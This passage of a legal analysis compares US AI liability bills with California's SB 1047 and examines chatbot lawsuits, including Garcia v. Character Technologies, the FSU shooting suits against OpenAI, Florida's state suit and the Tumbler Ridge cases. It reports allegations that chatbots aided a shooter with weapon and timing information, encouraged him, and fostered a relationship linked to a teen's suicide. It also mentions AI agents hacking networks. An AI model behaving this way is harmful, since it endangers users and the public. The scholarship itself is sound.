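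| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, for developers that publish safety documents | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Back in committee, May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Breach of duties to publish, report and undergo audits | Catastrophic risks | Signed July 2026 |
| Senator Hawley's planned bill | Recklessness | Attacks by AI agents | Announced September 2026 |

In Illinois, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), proposed a recklessness standard. The bill, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026, provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model's risks. The developer could instead accept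 the European Union's safety requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models.

Illinois's SB 3444 borrowed SB 1047's phrase "materially enabled", also without defining it. The vague wording would have exposed developers to more claims in California but protected them from more in Illinois, where "critical harm" defined the harms for which the bill limited their liability. Using the term this way created an odd threshold. If a model helped someone poison 99 people, the victims could have sued its developer for ordinary negligence, but 100 victims would have had to prove recklessness or intent.

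*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. An Anthropic official called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours using tort law against catastrophic risks, thought the bill would give developers nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

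A month later OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer stated that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to an account quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She explained that OpenAI had liked the bill's contribution to a common national approach and had said nothing about the safe harbor. The Illinois General Assembly's record for *SB3444* (2026) lists no vote, and the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May after three deadline extensions.

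Illinois instead passed SB 315, which both companies supported. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on California's SB 53 and New York's similar statute, with yearly outside audits added. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, and the act gives private citizens no new right to sue. The act neither adopts the shield nor creates a duty of reasonable care.

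The recklessness rule in SB 3444 resembles the standard in *Counterman*, so someone worried about speech might prefer it to SB 1047's. But SB 3444's liability shield covered much more than speech. It would have applied to a model that acted without human direction and wrecked a bank's computers, where the First Amendment gives no reason to require more than negligence. To avoid chilling useful answers, a legislature could have required recklessness only where the harm came from information and kept reasonable care for everything else, but neither bill drew that distinction.

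The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September, goes furthest in the other direction. It would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care over a product's design or warnings. The developer would also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it "exercised all possible care". The bill covers AI systems of any size and counts financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish as harm. Individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue.

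The AI LEAD Act includes a finding that it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". Courts would not defer to that finding, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* shows. If a plaintiff claimed that a chatbot's true answer had caused injury, strict liability would be hard to reconcile with *Smith*, where the Court allowed strict liability for food but not for books. SB 1047 was much safer on this point.

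The bill's negligence rule for design could also chill speech more than SB 1047's. A plaintiff suing over a dangerous design normally has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk. For a chatbot that gave a harmful answer, the obvious alternative is a stricter filter, which is always available. Whether that alternative was reasonable would depend on how much the jury valued the lawful answers the filter would have blocked, and the people who wanted those answers would not be in court.

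More recent federal proposals vary as widely. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would also allow both negligence and strict-liability claims. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. If that draft became law, a state law like SB 1047 might survive a First Amendment challenge and still have no effect.

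Hawley, who had co-sponsored strict liability for AI products in general, chose a higher standard of fault for hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported his plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and warned that hacking laws written for human offenders may fail because prosecutors must prove intent. From a free-speech point of view, Hawley's two standards are reversed. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network isn't communicating with anyone, so Congress could safely require little or no fault for it. The Constitution is most likely to require more fault when the liability is for what a chatbot tells a user.

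## What courts have done with chatbot cases since 2025

No court has yet decided whether a developer is liable for a mass-casualty attack. In the closest cases, families blame chatbots for a teenager's suicide and two mass shootings. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's answers are speech, but the case ended before an appeals court could review her decision.

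### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She sued Character Technologies, the company that ran the app, and Google, where its founders had worked on the underlying technology. Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to throw out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide.

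Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not alleged conduct that was outrageous enough, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law could give her a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

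Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But the company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and it relied mostly on comparisons with video games and social media. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and she thought the company had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model do the same.

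Conway also drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody v. NetChoice* about whether moderation by an AI is expressive. She concluded that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, which left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence. The law firm Akin's headline, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), is therefore accurate only in the narrow sense that Conway noted a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, though nobody in the case had claimed that it was.

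Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaints were about its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, an SB 1047 claim that a developer skipped its safety tests would count as a complaint about design, but a claim that the model explained a nerve agent too well would be much harder to separate from the ideas in the explanation.

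Conway also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the company. Aiding requires actual knowledge, and Garcia had alleged that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in the model from which the chatbot was supposedly derived. Google had also supplied computing services tailored to this one customer, whereas Twitter in *Taamneh* had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else. A developer's internal test results could likewise be evidence of what it knew. But Google allegedly knew that another company was selling a defective product, which is easier to prove than that a developer knew a particular user was planning an attack.

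### The request for an early appeal

Federal defendants usually can't appeal until a case ends, so Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal at once. FIRE, an outsider with an interest in the legal question, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It argued that early rulings on a new technology tend to last, citing a 1997 decision that read Section 230 broadly and that hundreds of courts have since followed.

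On the main question, FIRE argued that a model's output reflects the expressive choices of the people who trained it and the users who prompt it. It pointed out that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that using AI "might" make a difference. It also warned that if the output is not speech, the government could ban chatbots from criticising officials or mentioning the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War.

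People have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them, and FIRE argued that a chatbot's words could not defame anyone if they were not speech. But a state can define a "statement" for its libel law without deciding whether the First Amendment protects it. The court decisions that FIRE cited also support its position less than they seem to. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a California judge blocked a law on election deepfakes, but people choose to make and post those videos. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an Illinois judge protected a video game's algorithms because they generated words and images that their human creators intended, but a developer doesn't intend each answer its chatbot gives.

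The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital-rights groups, also argued in a joint brief that chatbot output can reflect human expression and that users have a right to receive it.

The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered these arguments. Conway's order binds no other judge, but it is still useful to people defending laws like SB 1047 because it shows that a federal judge may expect a developer to explain why its model's output is speech. Conway did not address whether a state may penalise accurate instructions, since Garcia's complaint was about an emotional relationship, not information.

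### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee, and wounded at least five other people. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student, who has pleaded not guilty. *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026) reported that his trial would begin in October 2026.

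Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) relies on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that over several months Ikner talked with ChatGPT about his loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified guns and ammunition from his photographs, explained how to use them, told him when the student union was busiest and described what makes a shooting national news. On the day of the attack, she says, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described the likely public reaction.

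Joshi alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner useful information and encouraged him, and that OpenAI had no working system to recognise a threat and pass the conversation to a person who could call the police. The second allegation raises fewer First Amendment problems, because OpenAI could have answered every question and still alerted someone. But a reviewer could have recognised the threat only from what Ikner and the chatbot wrote, so their words would be central evidence for both allegations.

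Her claims against OpenAI require different degrees of fault. She accuses the company of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and seeks punitive damages for it. She also claims strict liability for a defect in ChatGPT's design. Other claims are for negligent design, failure to warn the public, and negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it.

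Joshi argues that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT more safely, with features such as filters on answers, software that detects a user's intent, and human review. She also lists independent audits, more thorough attempts to provoke dangerous output before release, and delaying a release when tests reveal a risk. SB 1047 would have required some of the same precautions against much larger harms. In a suit like Joshi's, a jury decides after the event which precautions a reasonable company would have taken, whereas under SB 1047 developers would have known in advance that they had to test and undergo audits.

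She also expects OpenAI to invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, but argues that it doesn't apply because ChatGPT composes its own answers. If a court disagreed, Section 230 could override any state law that made developers liable for a model's answers, even if the First Amendment allowed that law.

Other suits followed. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). In the same federal court, Madison Askins and Elizabeth Mall each filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant.

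### OpenAI's answer

When Joshi sued, an OpenAI spokesman told Gold that ChatGPT had given factual answers, with information that was widely available from public sources on the internet, and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company has since asked the court to dismiss the suits:

- In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, Curley (2026) reported.
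- In October it asked for the dismissal of three suits. Field (2026) reported its arguments that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, "much less a defective one".
- In November, after plaintiffs had amended their suits, it argued that established law does not recognise their claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026).

The court does not appear to have ruled on the November motion yet.

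The widow of one of the victims has replied that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). "Conduct" is a sensible word for a plaintiff, since it describes the failure to review a dangerous conversation more easily than the answers in it. But the government also used that label in *Holder*, and the Court still applied a demanding test.

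Critics of these suits can make a good argument that people often ask for the same facts for ordinary reasons. Hunters and new gun owners ask how to load a shotgun, students ask when the union will be crowded, and reporters and researchers ask about media coverage of shootings. A filter strict enough to refuse Ikner would have refused many of them too, and he could have found the information elsewhere in minutes. FIRE warned in *Garcia* that such liability would leave users with only bland ideas fit for the most sensitive people. It cited *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), in which a federal judge in Florida refused to hold television networks liable for violence that a boy had supposedly learned from their programmes.

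The strongest part of Joshi's case is her reply that the conversations, taken together, would have alarmed any "thinking human". A librarian who is asked when the student union is busiest doesn't know that the same man has been asking about guns and school shootings. ChatGPT had much of that history, and Joshi alleges that it recalled earlier conversations.

However, storing the conversation does not mean OpenAI knew what was in it, and perhaps no employee read it before the shooting. If none did, a claim for aiding the crime would probably fail, but in a negligence suit a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have reviewed it.

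### Why *Braun* matters in Florida

Federal judges in Florida have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, which decided *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune*, the case about the "GUN FOR HIRE" advertisement. *Braun* applied Georgia negligence law, so it doesn't settle what duty OpenAI owed under Florida law. But if the court reaches the First Amendment, it will have to consider *Braun*'s requirement that the danger be clear from the words themselves.

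That limit would help OpenAI with most of Ikner's questions. A question about a safety catch is innocent on its face, and *Braun* did not require a publisher to investigate its customers. Joshi's case would be stronger on the alleged messages from the day of the attack, when Ikner asked about a shooting at his own university and how to operate a gun. OpenAI can reply that frightened students ask about shootings too. Joshi can also argue that a company with months of one person's private messages is in a different position from the magazine in *Braun*, which saw one short advertisement.

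A court could also decide that *Braun* doesn't apply because it concerned advertising. OpenAI would then ask for a rule requiring at least recklessness. Joshi alleges both carelessness and conscious disregard of the danger, so even that rule might not end her case before trial.

### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

In April 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility" for the FSU shooting. Joshi quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". A prosecution would be difficult because ChatGPT isn't a person, and someone at OpenAI would ordinarily need to have had the intent.

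On 1 June, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier brought a civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court. He called it the first such suit by a state in a press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). He accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims for product liability, negligence and unfair or deceptive trade practices. Florida wants civil penalties and a court order that would include a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the suit also cites the FSU shooting.

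Florida is seeking penalties from OpenAI in this suit, as California could have under SB 1047. But much of the suit concerns what OpenAI told the public about its product. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so Florida could win that part without any ruling on ChatGPT's answers. Under SB 1047, though, a developer that was open about its model's dangers could still have breached its duty to take reasonable care.

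In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (*Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, Mealey's, 2026). State judges will therefore hear Florida's claims while a federal judge hears the families' claims, and the two courts may disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is speech.

Later that month the Attorney General asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. If the judge ordered OpenAI to change what ChatGPT tells users, the company could appeal, arguing that the order restricted speech before trial. An injunction under SB 1047 would have faced a similar objection, which an order about children's data would not test.

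### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account and the company had closed it, but nobody told the police. In April Altman apologised to the town, and seven families sued him and OpenAI, alleging that the company and its chatbot were complicit, Gold reported.

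These suits are the furthest from liability for providing information. The families can argue that OpenAI knew enough to close the account, so it should have called the police. That duty wouldn't require the company to withhold answers from anyone. It would also avoid the problem of innocent users who ask the same questions, since staff had already identified this account as dangerous.

In a related case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Later decisions have mostly limited this duty to victims whom the therapist could identify, which might defeat a claim over an attack on a whole school. OpenAI would also argue that the duty doesn't apply to it because it isn't its users'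 therapist.

A duty to report may also deter people from discussing violent thoughts, or researching a violent novel, if they expect the company to contact the police. OpenAI has voluntarily accepted some of that risk. According to Gold, it said in April that a human reviewer would check flagged accounts and consider whether to notify the authorities. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General, but that duty concerned dangerous models and would not normally have covered a threat from one user with a gun.

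### Comparison with SB 1047

| | Who sues | Fault required | Harm | Information at issue | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Victim's mother | None for a defective product; carelessness for negligence | One death, the user's own | Little; mainly an emotional relationship | Mostly common law |
| *Joshi* and related suits | Victims and families | From none (defective product) to gross negligence | Two deaths and several injuries | Public facts, according to OpenAI | Mostly common law |
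| Florida's civil suit | The state | Depends on the claim | Harms to users and the public, including the FSU shooting | Partly OpenAI's own statements about safety | Common law and consumer-protection statutes |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Victims' families | Families allege complicity | Eight deaths | Mainly what OpenAI knew and didn't report | Mostly common law |
| SB 1047 | The state | Failure to take reasonable care | Duties aimed at mass casualties or, in some categories, $500 million of damage | Not reasonably available to an ordinary person | Statute |

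SB 1047 would not have covered the FSU shooting, because its weapons category did not include guns and two deaths are far below the scale of its other categories. Even in a larger attack, its exclusion for public information would probably have covered most of what ChatGPT allegedly told Ikner. Joshi can sue over those answers only because ordinary tort law has no such exclusion. A jury deciding whether OpenAI's answers caused the deaths may consider that the facts were public, but no statute requires it to disregard the answers for that reason.

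People who opposed SB 1047 because it might punish developers for repeating public facts therefore have more reason to worry about these suits than about the bill. The suits can also require less fault, since a plaintiff claiming a product was defective doesn't have to prove carelessness. But Joshi has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death before she can collect anything, whereas under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction before anybody was hurt.

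The difference between common law and statute matters most for the question of duty. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, so a federal judge must predict how Florida's courts would develop their law, and judges are often reluctant to extend a duty to a new kind of business. If SB 1047 had become law, it would have settled that question in California by statute. A developer could then have argued only that it took reasonable care, that its breach did not cause the harm, or that the statute was invalid.

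### What a ruling would tell us

If OpenAI wins, the ruling's relevance to SB 1047 will depend on the judge's reasons. The judge could find that, under Florida law, OpenAI had no duty to warn or ChatGPT is not a product. Neither finding would have protected a developer under SB 1047, which created its own duty and did not require a model to be a product. Judges also try to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so OpenAI could well win without any ruling on free speech.

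A ruling that the First Amendment protects accurate answers, even for a user who goes on to kill people, would be a serious setback for laws like SB 1047, especially if the judge required proof that the company intended to help. California could still argue that the FSU case involved public facts about ordinary guns, and that expert help with a pathogen is harder to find and far more dangerous. If the judge ruled for the company because the information was public, the ruling might even help California, since SB 1047 had an exclusion for such information.

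If the plaintiffs survive the motions to dismiss, the judge may, like Conway, say only that it is too early to decide whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. That would let the plaintiffs gather evidence, and they might learn what OpenAI's tests had shown and whether anyone had read Ikner's messages. OpenAI might then settle, which would again leave the constitutional question open.

A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would be much more informative. If it held that a chatbot's output isn't speech, the main objection to SB 1047 would be much weaker in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, although California's courts could disagree. If it held that the output is speech but allowed liability under the *Braun* standard, a state could probably make developers pay damages if they ignored clear warnings. It would still be unclear whether the state could also fine them or stop a release, because plaintiffs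 in the private suits ask for compensation after an injury.
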